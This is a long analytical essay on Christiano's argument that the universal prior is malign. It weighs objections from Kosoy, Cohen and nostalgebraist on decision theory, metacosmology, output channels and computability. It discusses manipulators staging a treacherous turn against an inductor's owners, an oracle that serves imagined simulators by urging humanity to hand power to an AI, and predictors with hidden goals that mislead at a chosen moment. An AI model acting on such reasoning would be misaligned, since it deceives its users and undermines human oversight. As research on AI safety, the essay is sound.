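Evidential reasoners ask how much more likely the inductor is to expect writing if they write than if they don't. They write when that increase in probability, multiplied by 1,000, is more than 1. If the probability is 50% when they refrain, they should write only if writing raises it above 50.1%. A rise to 60% is worth 100 units, while a rise to 50.05% is worth only half a unit. In Newcomb's problem, the sure amount is also a thousandth of the prize, so the required increase is the same.

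Their choice can be evidence about an inductor that has never considered their civilization in particular, because it is evidence about civilizations like theirs. Suppose they think it equally likely that 45% or 55% of civilizations that reason as they do will write. The inductor has computed which figure is right and predicts manipulation only if it is 55%. By Bayes's rule, the higher figure is 55% likely if they find themselves writing and 45% likely if they find themselves refraining. The difference of ten percentage points is worth 100 units to them, although their choice changes neither the proportion nor the inductor's estimate of it.

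A functional reasoner's choice depends on where the correlation comes from. If the other civilizations use the same decision procedure, its output determines what all of them do, and the functional reasoner writes. But suppose the inductor predicts that certain laws of physics tend to produce bold species, and that bold species will write. A civilization that decides to write then learns that it is probably bold, which is evidence that the inductor predicts writing. However, the inductor never modeled the civilization's deliberation and would have made the same prediction whatever the civilization decided. The functional reasoner therefore doesn't write, as in the example of the gene. An evidential reasoner may write, unless the civilization already knew how bold it was.

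Functional decision theory also has a problem that is acute here. The manipulators have to ask what the inductor would conclude if their procedure gave a different answer. But a fixed procedure with fixed inputs has only one answer, so the question supposes something logically impossible, like asking what else would be true if 7 were even. Researchers have no agreed way of answering such questions. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy describes one formal attempt in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview about her theory of agents that do not treat their own viewpoint as special. For each policy, her agents suppose that the computation they consist of produces outputs consistent with it, and they choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. They need no physical link to the places where the consequences occur.

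Christiano said that his argument had left these questions aside. He listed several ways the manipulators could tie the inductor's conclusions closely enough to their own actions. They might adopt their policy early enough for the inductor to reason about it, be predictable enough that their behaviour and the inductor's forecast are correlated, or live in the kind of prior that a machine with reflective oracles can run. He wrote that if they can't influence beliefs about themselves, they can't influence beliefs about anything.

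He also conceded that the manipulators' probability falls if only a small fraction of agents reason in the required way, and that "the whole argument breaks down" if none do. He expected this to be the main point of disagreement for many people. The argument depends on how the civilizations inside the programs reason, not on how we do. A reader who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem need not reject the argument for that reason, if enough civilizations elsewhere would take only one. If one in a thousand would, the manipulators' probability falls by a factor of a thousand, or about ten bits.

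Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but knows that a predictor will examine them next week, has a causal reason to become a person who takes one box, because the change will improve the result of the examination. The manipulators have no such reason when the inductor only reasons about them. Nothing they do has a causal effect on its universe, so by causal standards, changing themselves early is as useless as writing late.

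### When the inductor simulates early history

Christiano described the possibility that an inductor unable to simulate a civilization's whole history might still simulate its beginning, or some individuals or algorithms, to see whether civilizations really do commit themselves to manipulating the prior. The inductor would use the results to reason about what their programs eventually print. This gives people an ordinary causal reason to make the commitment, and Christiano thought it was, in some sense, the most robust version of the argument.

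Suppose a young civilization is considering whether to commit its descendants to writing on channels billions of years later. It knows that inductors elsewhere may be simulating young civilizations at exactly this point, and that it may be in one of those simulations. If so, committing causes the inductor to record a commitment, which raises the probability the inductor assigns to manipulation. Otherwise, its descendants will have to spend resources on the attempt.

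With the earlier figures, a civilization in the simulation gains 1,000 by committing and loses nothing, because the simulation stops long before it would have to carry out the commitment. A civilization outside the simulation loses 1. If *s* is now the probability of being in the simulation, committing is worthwhile when 1,000 × *s* is more than 1 − *s*, so *s* need only exceed 1 in 1,001. This assumes that a single commitment determines the inductor's expectation. If the inductor samples 100 civilizations and each commitment raises its expectation by only one percentage point, the gain is 10 and *s* has to exceed 1 in 11, or about 9%. Causal reasoners therefore want inductors to check a few civilizations closely.

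Evidential and functional reasoners have the same reason to commit, plus a second one that applies even if they are certain they are outside the simulation. The simulated civilization reasons as they do, so evidential reasoners can treat their own decision as evidence of what it decides, and functional reasoners can treat both decisions as the output of the same procedure.

The theories differ again on whether to carry out the plan when the time comes. Suppose the descendants of a causal reasoner know that they are billions of years past any point an inductor could have simulated. Writing now lowers their utility by 1 and has no effect on the record, so they will stop unless something prevents them. The founders therefore need a binding commitment, such as machinery that later generations cannot switch off, or successors who want to carry out the plan for its own sake. Merely announcing the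 plan would achieve little, because an inductor that models causal reasoners accurately would discount the announcement.

Evidential reasoners may also lose interest. Their records of their early history show them what the inductor would have seen in the simulation, so their present choice tells them little more about what it saw. If the inductor also extrapolated from that history to their later behaviour, their choice is still evidence of what it concluded, and they still have some reason to write.

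Functional and updateless reasoners would carry out the plan without being forced to, because the plan they are following includes the sacrifice. Such a policy can require them to take the lower of two payoffs even when they know both for certain. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, for example, the updateless player sees the million and still leaves the $1,000 behind. It is also unclear how much of its knowledge a civilization should set aside when it judges its policies. The best policy could depend on whether it judges them as they looked before it discovered that its physics was simple, or before it knew that it existed at all.

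Timing limits the usefulness of the early check. In Christiano's story, the inhabitants discover only late in their history that their laws are simple. A simulation of their first few thousand years would end long before that, when they had no particular reason to think that any inductor favoured them. They could commit at this stage to attempting manipulation if their universe turns out to be simple enough, but a young civilization would have to think of this and take it seriously while it still had much else to worry about. If it thinks of this only after the simulated period, it no longer has a causal reason to commit.

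Simulating an algorithm would avoid part of this problem. If a civilization lets a program make its decisions and fixes the program's code in advance, an inductor that works out the code can run it on situations that will arise much later. The inductor can then check the civilization's later behaviour as well as its promise.

Kosoy's theory limits how far an inductor can shorten the simulation. She told AXRP that her agents take no responsibility for what a copy does if its history is not continuous. If somebody starts a copy partway through with invented memories, or with memories of doing what the agent would never have done, the agent treats the copy's behaviour as an outside event. She adopted this rule because an agent that might always be such a copy could never trust its memories enough to learn from them. A civilization that followed the rule would ignore an inductor that simulated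 only the day of the decision, but would care about one that ran the civilization's history from the start. Every program in the universal prior does run that history from the start if somebody runs it.

### Metacosmology

An inductor that runs nothing has to obtain its expectations about manipulators by thought alone. Kosoy gives the fullest account of how this could happen in her review of Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. She describes a being of godlike intelligence whom seven wizards summon to save their world. The being has no memories but soon masters the local science. It still wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid, or a random clump of water in the sea. The laws of its world do not answer this. It wants a theory that explains its own observations, which depend on who it is as well as on the laws.

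The being therefore develops *metacosmology*, the study of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what kinds of minds and civilizations arise there. Each universe is far too complicated to predict in detail, but the being can estimate some statistical properties of the whole collection. It finds that many simple universes contain civilizations that would be inclined to simulate a world like its own. They would focus on its point of view and encode the result in the simplest parts of their physics that they can control, so that it will conclude that it is in their simulation. The being does conclude this. In one ending it then starts to fulfill their wishes, and in another it predicts how they will alter the simulation.

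The being favors the simulation explanation because it needs much shorter bridge rules, Kosoy's term for the part of a hypothesis that connects a universe to the reasoner's data. It also explains why the being sees what it sees, which would have no explanation in an ordinary world. On the AXRP podcast, Kosoy suggested that the difference might be a hundred bits, which would make the simulation 2^100 times as likely as an ordinary world.

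Simulators can influence an inductor that knows only the distribution of possible simulators. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* describes a hypothetical oracle that concludes it is in a simulation and outputs whatever the most likely simulators would want, such as advice to accept an unfair treaty with aliens. The oracle can give advice that suits its simulators without knowing which ones it has, because all of them would benefit if humanity handed power to an AI that estimated the distribution of simulators' values and then served that distribution.

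If the inductor uses only averages, one civilization's choice of whether to write hardly affects the inductor's estimate, and the inductor may serve that civilization's values even if it writes nothing. A civilization's reason to write then depends almost entirely on how many others decide the same way. Metacosmology must therefore also cover how civilizations reason. Even with full information about what every civilization wants, an inductor could not estimate how many would act on those wants without also knowing what fraction of them take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

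Kosoy thinks that the exact universal prior is not essential, and that any reasoner is vulnerable to this influence if it prefers simple explanations, looks for hypotheses that directly predict its own observations, and is powerful enough to do metacosmology. She considers it dangerous to rely on a system being too weak for metacosmology, because that protection disappears as systems improve. Her view extends the possible targets well beyond ideal inductors. But the argument also depends on metacosmology being possible, and nobody has produced even one of the statistics it requires.

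One reader of the review could not imagine believing any argument of this sort with more than 95% confidence, since there would always be doubt about whether metacosmology was the right thing to think about. Kosoy replied that the reader felt this way because they didn't actually know metacosmology. She asked them to imagine that it might one day use the simulation hypothesis to explain the exact values of physical constants, when nothing else could. That would be impressive evidence, but it is only hypothetical.

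The same reader asked whether Kosoy, after enough study, would believe the manipulators' story herself, and if not, why an intelligent machine should. She answered that the argument depends on one's point of view. It is persuasive to the summoned being, because manipulators have a reason to single it out, but less persuasive to a milkmaid who learned the same metacosmology, because nobody would bother to target her. Two people who start with the same prior and share what they know should normally end up agreeing, but here each starts from a prior about their own observations. Kosoy conjectures that agents built on her theory would still agree.

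If the reasoning is sound, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged the inductor. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes its author's earlier view that a well-founded prior tracks reality. On that view, if the prior gives significant weight to the possibility of simulators who will interfere, we should too, and the supposed attack is only good inference. The author moved away from this position after talking to several researchers, including Kosoy.

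An inductor could try to escape manipulation by adopting a policy of refusing to be swayed. A comment beneath *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that to choose such a policy, the inductor needs beliefs about its situation, and these come from the same prior. To the inductor, the manipulators are part of what it believes about the world, and a suspicion that manipulators have shaped its beliefs would be another belief of the same kind.

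## Can a civilization expect any effect if it never sees its own output?

A civilization may accept that its choices can influence an inductor and still have no idea what to do. It wants the inductor to predict a 1, but it can't see the output of the program it lives in, so it can never observe whether a particular arrangement of matter prints a 1, a 0 or nothing. Michael Cohen, the sceptical commenter of the earlier sections, thought this ignorance makes the plan pointless. If every act is as likely to print the wrong bit as the right one, no act is better than any other, and a rational civilization won't try.

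### The write-only tape

Cohen pictured each program as a Turing machine with several tapes. The simulated universe develops on the work tapes, which the machine both reads and writes, and an input tape supplies random bits. The machine writes its predictions on an output tape that it never reads. The output has no effect on the work tapes, so nothing inside the universe is evidence about it. One work tape might carry an exact copy of the output, but inhabitants who studied that tape couldn't tell that it was a copy.

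The rules for printing are also independent of the rules for everything else. Take a machine with ten internal states that reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. It can be in 10 × 2³ = 80 different situations, and in each one it can be programmed to print a 0, a 1 or nothing. That makes 3^80, or about 10^38, possible sets of printing instructions, all equally probable and compatible with the same physics. Even if the inhabitants discover that state 7 is responsible for most of the large-scale order in their universe, they have no reason to think that the machine prints anything in that state.

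For every set of instructions that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally probable set prints a 0 in the same situation. Cohen concluded that intelligence and effort don't help, just as they don't help anyone predict a fair coin toss.

Christiano's original post mentioned signalling the channel to the inhabitants. Cohen replied that only the machine's instructions could do this, by giving the inhabitants true beliefs about the channel without evidence. A program might instead mark one place as special and rely on superstition, but the superstition would have to match how the program actually reads that place, and other inhabitants might want the place for religious purposes. Christiano agreed that implanting beliefs is impractical and said that he had put the point confusingly. In his account, the inhabitants guess which channel is read, without anyone signalling it to them.

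Cohen also doubted that inhabitants should guess that their universe's output is read from simple places. Inhabitants who want influence might as well assume that their program has a large posterior share, since their efforts matter most in that case. Such a program must be among the simplest that print what it prints. If its bits came from a simple part of the universe, a much shorter program could print them without simulating the rest. So the output probably comes from complicated features, such as the workings of society, and to control it the inhabitants would have to change things that everyone else cares about. If one person in a thousand wanted to do this, the other 999 would probably refuse. The best plan Cohen could think of, though he considered it unlikely to work, was to make the world go the way one would like observers to think worlds go. For example, someone might try to show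 that virtue is rewarded, or that nuclear waste is easy to store cheaply.

### What a wrong guess prints

Christiano's first reply was that the manipulators want to raise the weight of a long sequence, not a single bit. They write all of it themselves, both the data the inductor has already seen and the bit they want it to expect next. If they have misunderstood the encoding, they get the whole sequence wrong, and the inductor's data rule out their program before its last bit can affect the prediction.

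Suppose the inductor has received 0110 and the manipulators want it to predict 1 next. They can produce two kinds of photon, A and B, at energies that never occur in nature. Two programs, each 500 bits long, simulate their universe and print one bit for each such photon. One program prints 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other does the reverse. The intended model is 510 bits long and prints 0 next.

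| What the manipulators send | Printed if A means 1 | Printed if B means 1 | Inductor's probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B A A B A | 01101 | 10010 | 99.9% |
| A B B A B | 10010 | 01101 | 99.9% |
| Nothing | nothing | nothing | close to 0 |

Whichever message the civilization sends, one program prints 01101 and the other prints 10010. The second output contradicts the data at the first bit, so that program adds nothing to the probability of either continuation. The first program outweighs the intended model by 1,024 to 1. Cohen's symmetry does make the two messages equally good. But the civilization has to choose between writing and not writing, and the symmetry doesn't make those equal.

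The symmetry defeats the manipulators when there are no earlier data. If they send a single A and hope that the inductor will expect a 1 as its first bit, one program prints 1, the other prints 0, and the two cancel. Christiano agreed that nobody can raise the fraction of sequences that begin with 1, or change any other property that reverses when every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. In the photon example, a single bit of earlier data is enough to break the tie.

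Some stranger rules read the first four photons correctly and reverse only the fifth, but they have to specify where the reversal happens. For a sequence of a million bits, that typically takes about 20 bits, so each such rule has about a millionth of the plain rule's weight. Cohen's machine with 80 situations is another example. Reversing one of its printing instructions changes every bit that the instruction prints. If the instruction that prints the last bit also printed some earlier ones, reversing it would already have contradicted the data.

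Cohen agreed that the manipulators could favour a 1 if they knew their program had printed the right data so far, and asked what happens if they don't know. Christiano answered that their goal was still to raise the probability of the full sequence. They supply the earlier data along with the final bit, so they don't need to know what any program has printed. Learning what data the inductor has seen is still necessary, but it is a separate problem from reading their own output.

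### Channels within reach

The manipulators can also write on many channels at once. Besides a single cell of the Game of Life read at regular intervals, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* mentions the presence or absence of a pattern in a particular region, and whether the total number of live cells is odd or even. A civilization that has reached the cell or the region can control what a program reads there. It could control whether the total is odd or even only by keeping track of every live cell in the universe, including those it can never reach. Christiano thought manipulators can ignore the channels they can't control, which are the great majority, and write on as many of the others as their resources allow.

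He then compared the channels they can control with a recording on Earth. If our physics were the Game of Life, a camera's data would be stored as magnetized spots on a hard drive moving through space, and each spot would be made of a vast number of cells. None of the simple printing rules in Cohen's example could read it. A program would need many extra instructions to find the drive, follow it and turn its magnetization into bits.

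A civilization that knows its physics can make the data much easier to read. It might force one cell to take the desired values over consecutive time steps. It could also make copies of the data. If a rule picks a location more or less at random, a quadrillion copies make it a quadrillion times more likely to read the data, a gain of about 50 bits.

Christiano illustrated the comparison with invented numbers. In his example, a fraction 2^(−1000) of all output rules read one particular camera on Earth, while 2^(−600) read the most energetic events in the universe, which the manipulators can produce. A civilization that writes with high-energy events will almost certainly fail to influence the output of any given program. But the inductor's predictions depend on the relative weights of the programs that fit its data, and these favour the manipulators by 400 bits.

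The intended model must also specify its own output rule, including where the camera is and whether a bright pixel counts as 1 or 0. The possible reversal of 0 and 1 halves the weight of both the manipulators and the intended model, so it cancels when the two are compared. The penalty for more complex encodings partly cancels too. If manipulators must guess among 1,024 equally likely ways of reading their signal, they lose ten bits, but a program that reads the camera's hard drive must also specify a format, and nobody designed that format to be easy for a Turing machine to read.

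This comparison also weakens Cohen's argument that the output must come from complicated features. A cell can be easy to locate even if its values are very hard to predict. If a civilization copies a million bits of camera data into that cell, a shorter program that leaves out the civilization would not print the same output. Cohen's inference holds for a simple place that nobody has touched, but manipulators would choose simple places in order to write something complicated there.

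Christiano thought the camera had one real advantage, which is that it exists early in history, when less is going on. A rule such as "find an interesting structure and read from it" is therefore more likely to pick it out. Manipulators write very late, when their universe may be full of interesting structures. He thought this effect was small. He tentatively concluded that manipulators have an overwhelming advantage if they devote a larger fraction of their universe to the project than the inductor's universe devotes to cameras, and do so for a much larger fraction of their history.

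Cohen objected that the manipulators shouldn't be compared with the camera, because they have to single out this particular camera's data from all the data they might have copied, and so lose weight just as the intended model does. Christiano replied that the weight they lose depends only on how many predictions they want to influence, since searching for those predictions adds no code to their program. With his invented fractions, and assuming that both universes have equally short laws, the manipulators could divide their effort equally among 2^400 sequences before the weight of each fell to the camera's. Cohen still thought that the manipulators' real competitor was a program that selects important predictions directly, without a civilization. He later estimated bits for the manipulators and this program, but the estimates depend heavily on how many civilizations would make the attempt.

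### Acting without feedback

The inhabitants in Christiano's story keep writing forever without learning whether it has worked. Cohen thought this was like settling a question by tossing a coin and then treating the answer as knowledge. He compared them to a gambler who can either take a guaranteed 0.9 or play a machine that pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. A sensible gambler takes the 0.9 and doesn't toss a coin to decide what to believe about the machine. Acting on a randomly chosen belief can be a good strategy when later plays reveal the truth, because the gambler learns from mistakes, but the inhabitants never find out whether they were wrong.

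But they can write on a channel without believing that any program reads it, as long as they compare the expected effect of writing with that of doing something else. If one program in 2^600 reads the channel, writing has some expected effect on the inductor, unlike silence. The equivalent of the gambler's certain 0.9 is whatever they could do at home with the same resources, so Cohen's example bears on how much of those resources they should devote to writing, but gives them no reason to think that they are powerless.

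There may also be no hidden fact for feedback to reveal. On Christiano's account, infinitely many programs contain the inhabitants, so they need to know the total weight of the programs that read each channel. That total is a mathematical fact, which they can investigate by studying their physics and the languages in which other civilizations define their priors. They would learn very little about the other programs from a report that one had printed the right sequence.

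Cohen preferred to say that each inhabitant lives in one machine and doesn't know which one. He pointed out that the two descriptions give the same numbers if the inhabitant weighs the machines by the universal prior. If no act changes the probability that "my" machine prints a sequence with some property, then no act changes the weight of such sequences in the universal prior either.

When Cohen worked through this version, he found an exception to his argument. Suppose the inhabitants want the output to contain a particular string of 1,000 bits. They expect their program's output to be fairly simple to describe given a description of their world. If they write the string somewhere in that world, an output that contains it becomes simpler to describe, and therefore more probable. Cohen withdrew his claim that they were completely ignorant. He still maintained that their control would be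 extremely limited and imprecise however intelligent they were, because simple alterations of the string, such as its reversal, would become almost as likely to appear.

The concession gives Christiano most of what he needs, because an altered string usually contradicts the inductor's data and has no effect on the prediction. Control that is very slight in absolute terms can also be decisive. A given string of 1,000 bits turns up at a given place in random output with probability 2^(−1000). If a civilization writes the string and a rule that finds the copy takes 600 bits, the probability rises to about 2^(−600), which is still practically zero but 2^400 times larger. Cohen added that civilizations with so little influence might concentrate on copying a few worlds, in which case ours would probably escape. That gives the manipulators no reason to stop, though, since they can gain from whichever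 worlds they choose.

Lack of feedback does make shared mistakes hard to detect. A civilization that writes on a thousand channels is protected if it has misjudged one of them, but not if it has made the same mistake about all of them. For instance, if it has misunderstood which languages inductors use, it could work for a billion years on channels that have almost no weight in any prior that matters. Engineers on Earth discover such errors when a machine fails, but manipulators can test their methods only on simulated inductors, which would share any mistake they have made about the real ones. They should therefore be less confident than their calculations alone would justify, and a cautious civilization might reduce its effort accordingly.

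### Is deviation suicide?

Cohen's other objection was that inhabitants who think they exist only while their output matches someone's data would see a treacherous turn as suicide. They don't know which part of their world the program prints, but that part has matched the data so far, so they should leave everything alone, or as Cohen put it, "Keep calm and carry on." He also saw no point in copying data from elsewhere, since the output already matches and the inhabitants have no reason to expect the data to diverge from it.

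The objection fails if the inductor only reasons about its programs. For inductors that do run them, Christiano pointed to channels that have not yet begun to print. The intended model prints nothing until somebody builds the camera, and a manipulator's channel can wait in the same way. Until then, the inhabitants have no record of correct predictions to protect. If they have carried on as usual when the channel opens, it will print whatever happens to be there, and the program will almost certainly fail within a few dozen bits. So even people who care only about survival have a reason to work out the inductor's observations and copy them.

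Cohen doubted that the inhabitants would believe in such a delay. He expected most simple machines to start printing long before life evolved, because an instruction to wait for life would need a cumbersome description of what counts as life. But the instruction doesn't have to mention life. "Wait 10^100 steps" is short, though the inhabitants would have to guess exactly when printing starts. A rule that starts printing at the first photon above a certain energy avoids that difficulty, because the inhabitants decide when to produce the photon.

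The alternative is that a channel was printing before anyone controlled it and happened to be right. If it printed 1,000 bits unrelated to the inductor's data, the chance that they all matched is 2^(−1000). A delay that adds 20 or even 100 bits to the program is far more probable. The main exception is the intended model, whose output matches because it describes the real source of the data. Its inhabitants include the people who built the camera, and they aren't manipulators.

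Late channels do not fully answer Cohen, though, because they explain only why people in a running program would begin to copy the data. After those people have copied a million bits correctly, a treacherous turn would still contradict the next real bit and might end the run. Whether they take that risk depends on what they want. They may go ahead if they value a galaxy of happy lives elsewhere more than their own continuation, particularly if they expect the inductor's owners to switch off the machine soon after making their decision. They may also go ahead if they share Christiano's view that ending one program does not end them. But people who reject that view and value survival above everything else will keep predicting accurately for as long as the machine runs, and an inductor that relies on them will get the right answers.

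## Can a civilization predict an inductor whose method cannot be computed?

To copy an inductor's data and then mislead its owners, manipulators must know what data it receives and what its owners will do with its predictions. Christiano expected them to find this out by simulation or, failing that, through a scientific project lasting billions of years. But no program can compute the universal prior, and the manipulators live inside a program. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that they therefore couldn't work out how to use any influence they had.

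### Why no program can compute the prior

M(x) is the combined weight of every program whose output begins with x. One way to estimate it is to run the first thousand programs for a thousand steps each and add up the weights of those that have printed x, then repeat with a million programs and a million steps, and so on. The total never falls, because printed output can't be erased, and it approaches M(x) from below. In the vocabulary of *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*, the prior is enumerable but not finitely computable.

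The method provides no way to know when to stop. Suppose that after a trillion steps, the programs that have printed x and then a 0 have a combined weight of 2^(−500), while those that have printed x and then a 1 have 2^(−510). The estimated chance of a 0 is 99.9%. But one program of 480 bits is still running and has printed nothing. If it eventually prints x followed by a 1, it will outweigh all the others by about a million to one and reverse the forecast. If it never prints anything, the forecast stands. A general method for telling these cases apart would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

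A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as they rise. Predictions are therefore only *limit computable*, according to Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), meaning that an algorithm converges to the right value but need not get closer at each step. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares this to an "anytime algorithm", which people can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. They cannot know how good that answer is.

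No computable predictor can match the universal prior, however clever its algorithm. Neth recounts an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can define a sequence that starts with a 0 and continues with whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or a 0 if the two are equal. The predictor never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance, so its probability for the whole sequence at least halves with each new bit. Yet a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and applying the same rule. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the universal prior gives every initial stretch of the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−1000). After 1,001 halvings, the predictor's probability is lower than that.

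Neth also shows that computable approximations can disagree permanently. Two exact Solomonoff priors based on different programming languages almost surely converge as data accumulate. But each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and if those sequences differ between two approximations, there may be a positive probability that the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement. Manipulators' own approximation, however good, may therefore be a poor guide to the inductor's, so they have to discover which one the inductor uses.

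### Influence without understanding, or understanding without influence

Christiano's manipulators look for universes where someone bases decisions on the universal prior. nostalgebraist asked what kind of universe that could be. If someone there uses the exact prior, the universe permits computations that no program can perform, so the manipulators can't simulate it. If the universe is computable, people there must use a computable substitute for the prior. The manipulators can simulate those people, but the substitute may give no weight to the manipulators' own program.

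nostalgebraist thought it would have very little. The universal prior ignores running time, but people who need an answer cannot. They have to drop programs that take too long, and they would probably prefer a method that actively favours fast programs, so that cutting the calculation short loses only the slow ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a prior of this kind, called the *speed prior*. A manipulator's program does badly by this standard because it has to run an entire universe, including galaxies irrelevant to the prediction, until life evolves and eventually starts writing.

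He argues that manipulators can't reason about the exact prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the substitute, which they can reason about.

A simple penalty on running time might subtract one bit each time the number of steps doubles. Suppose the intended model of the camera runs for 10^100 steps and the manipulators' program runs for 10^120. The model would lose about 332 bits and the manipulators' program about 399. The manipulators led by ten bits in the earlier example, so this penalty would put them about 56 bits behind. A strict time limit is harsher, since a program that has printed nothing by the deadline contributes nothing.

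A time limit might also exclude the intended model. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter proposed an inductor that gives equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and discards those that run too long. It keeps a version of Solomonoff's guarantee, because its total error is limited by the length of the shortest fast program that predicts well. Someone replied that such limits usually exclude our universe, which is extremely inefficient to simulate. The best remaining program would then be some shortcut that predicts the camera without simulating the physics behind it.

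Other comments there warned that this shortcut could be a capable predictor with goals of its own, which might wait for a good moment to mislead. Like Solomonoff's original guarantee, this one allows a single well-timed mistake. One participant offered to pay perhaps $400 for an explanation of why the guarantee would rule out such a mistake. But even if this danger is real, it gives a civilization in another universe no reason to write on a channel, because the misleading program has no connection to that civilization.

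It is also doubtful that every useful method favours fast programs. One of nostalgebraist's critics pointed to physics, where people accept simple theories even when nobody could simulate them in full, and then look for approximations that yield predictions. An inductor could likewise give the manipulators' universe weight for its simplicity and estimate its output by reasoning, without waiting for the slow program to finish.

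### A universe that lags behind itself

nostalgebraist had a second argument, which applies even if the substitute gives the manipulators' program some weight. Call the manipulators' universe A and the inductor's universe B. The inductor runs many programs, including the one for A. If people in A simulate B in full, their simulation therefore contains an inductor that is running a second copy of A. People in that copy simulate B in turn, and so on without end.

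Each copy of A runs more slowly than the one outside it. A's computers are only a part of A but must simulate all of B. The inductor is only a part of B, and it divides its time among many programs. Suppose the inner copy advances one step for every 1,000 steps of A, and the inhabitants start their simulation at step 1 billion, after life has evolved and built computers. They want to see the inductor read their channel at step 2 billion. The inner copy reaches that step when A is at about step 2 trillion. By then the inhabitants' own step 2 billion is long past, and they can no longer change what they wrote.

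Picking a later step makes no difference. The inner copy reaches step *t* when A is at step 1 billion + 1,000*t*, which is always later than *t*. Better computers would reduce the factor of 1,000, but it can't fall below one while the simulator is only part of the universe it simulates. So the inhabitants can never learn their next action from the simulation before they take it.

nostalgebraist allowed that they could guess that a channel the inductor has read once will be read again. He thought it would be much harder for them to decide what to write, because they would have to forecast events in B that their simulation had not yet reached, perhaps over an extremely long period.

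The manipulators can avoid the loop for at least one prediction. They need the inductor's data, which come from B, and they need to know how people in B will react to its answer, but they don't need to watch the inductor run A. They could simulate B without running the inductor inside it, stop when somebody asks for an important prediction, and continue the simulation twice, once with 0 as the answer and once with 1. Until somebody consults the inductor again, neither simulation contains a copy of A. If people in B relied on earlier predictions, the manipulators could use the real data in their place, since a good inductor's predictions would mostly have matched the data. They could then compare the two outcomes and write the bit they preferred on a channel that has not yet begun to print.

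This could work even when the inductor is exact. Another commenter imagined a computable universe where an app appears on someone's phone and instantly supplies the next bit of any file, chosen to give the shortest description. Apart from the app, the universe continues by its normal rules. A program could simulate its history perfectly until someone first used the app, then try each possible answer. So manipulators may be able to study a universe containing an uncomputable inductor, which weakens the first half of nostalgebraist's dilemma.

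The remaining obstacle is time. The inductor has to run A up to the point where the manipulators write, and by then A has already simulated B's history up to the question. Unless that simulation used large shortcuts, people in B would have to run A for longer than their universe had existed when they asked. An exact inductor could do so instantly, but a practical one would reach its time limit long before then. For a practical inductor that runs its programs, this limit is a more serious problem for manipulators than the self-reference.

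### Can reasoning replace simulation?

An inductor that reasons about programs without running them doesn't have this delay, and manipulators might reason about it in return. nostalgebraist found this hard to imagine. If one candidate understands a search well enough to steer it, the search seems unnecessary, because the searcher could ask that candidate what the search would find. Manipulation requires a candidate that can understand a search well enough to control it without being able to perform it.

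The critic who had pointed to physics replied that such gaps are common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, notice the other experts' weaknesses, and present advice accordingly. The expert doesn't need to build a copy of the government and fill it with copies of the experts. Someone objected that the other nine can do the same, so each expert has to reason about all ten. The critic answered that the experts are then playing a game in which everyone moves at once, and people can play such games well or badly even though they have to reason about each other's reasoning.

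Another participant suggested a geometry contest in which several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, each from different measurements. A skilled player who knows what kind of information the others have can work out who will get an exact answer and who will get only upper and lower limits, without modelling anybody's mind. This depends on all the players being perfectly skilled, since predicting their mistakes would require knowing much more about them.

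These examples show that people can forecast a process without reproducing it, but the experts have an easier task than the manipulators. An expert may need only a general sense of what officials like, while manipulators have to match the inductor's data bit for bit before their preferences can affect its predictions. If reasoning narrows a camera's recording to 2^100 equally likely sequences, and the manipulators divide their effort among them, each sequence gets 100 bits less weight. The intended model must also specify any truly random events in the recording, but it needs no extra bits for anything that follows from the laws of its universe. Abstract reasoning would be more useful for forecasting how people respond to a prediction, because the manipulators don't need every detail there.

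The inductor has the same difficulty if its universe is computable. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* lists this as an obstacle to manipulation, because the people the manipulators hope to influence must also reason about the manipulators, and presumably can do so only approximately. An inductor too crude to work out what the manipulators write won't be influenced by it.

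### Do small errors stay small?

Supporters of Christiano's argument usually treat the manipulators' approximation of the prior as exact and expect the error to make little difference. nostalgebraist questioned this with an analogy from applied mathematics. Physicists often solve a simple problem first and then add a complication of size ε. In a *regular* perturbation problem, a small ε changes the answer only slightly, but in a *singular* one, an arbitrarily small ε can change it greatly. For example, when air flows past a wing, a thin layer beside the surface behaves unlike the rest, and a model that leaves out this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

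Here ε is the gap between the universal prior and the manipulators' approximation of it. If ε were zero, the prior would contain programs that contained the same prior, so there would be only one prior to study. If ε is above zero, the manipulators' approximation contains universes with their own approximations. These may be coarser and contain further approximations. The top level depends on the whole series, and nostalgebraist didn't know whether the series converges. He also doubted that ε could be very small, because one program would have to approximate a calculation that involves every program.

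Giving every program a device that computes the universal prior wouldn't make ε zero. The programs would then be more powerful, and the prior over them would be a new one that the device couldn't compute. The mathematics behind this is well established. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same problem arises with any oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question.

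nostalgebraist's critic agreed that the manipulation argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't, and offered chess programs as evidence. To choose a move, a program has to consider how its opponent will respond to its own later moves. One common kind of program pretends that the players will choose the more distant moves at random, and it still plays quite well. Similar methods usually find good strategies in games where both players move at once and each must think about the other without end.

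Whether this carries over depends on how errors pass from one level to the next. If each level halves the error it receives, a complete mistake ten levels down changes the top level by about one part in a thousand. If each level doubles it, an error of one part in a million twenty levels down ruins the result. Crude guesses about distant moves work in chess because a strong position usually stays strong against many replies. Manipulators with a lead of hundreds of bits, as in Christiano's invented figures, would have a similar margin for error in the contest over weight, but they might have none in predicting what people will do over the next billion years.

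### Reflective oracles

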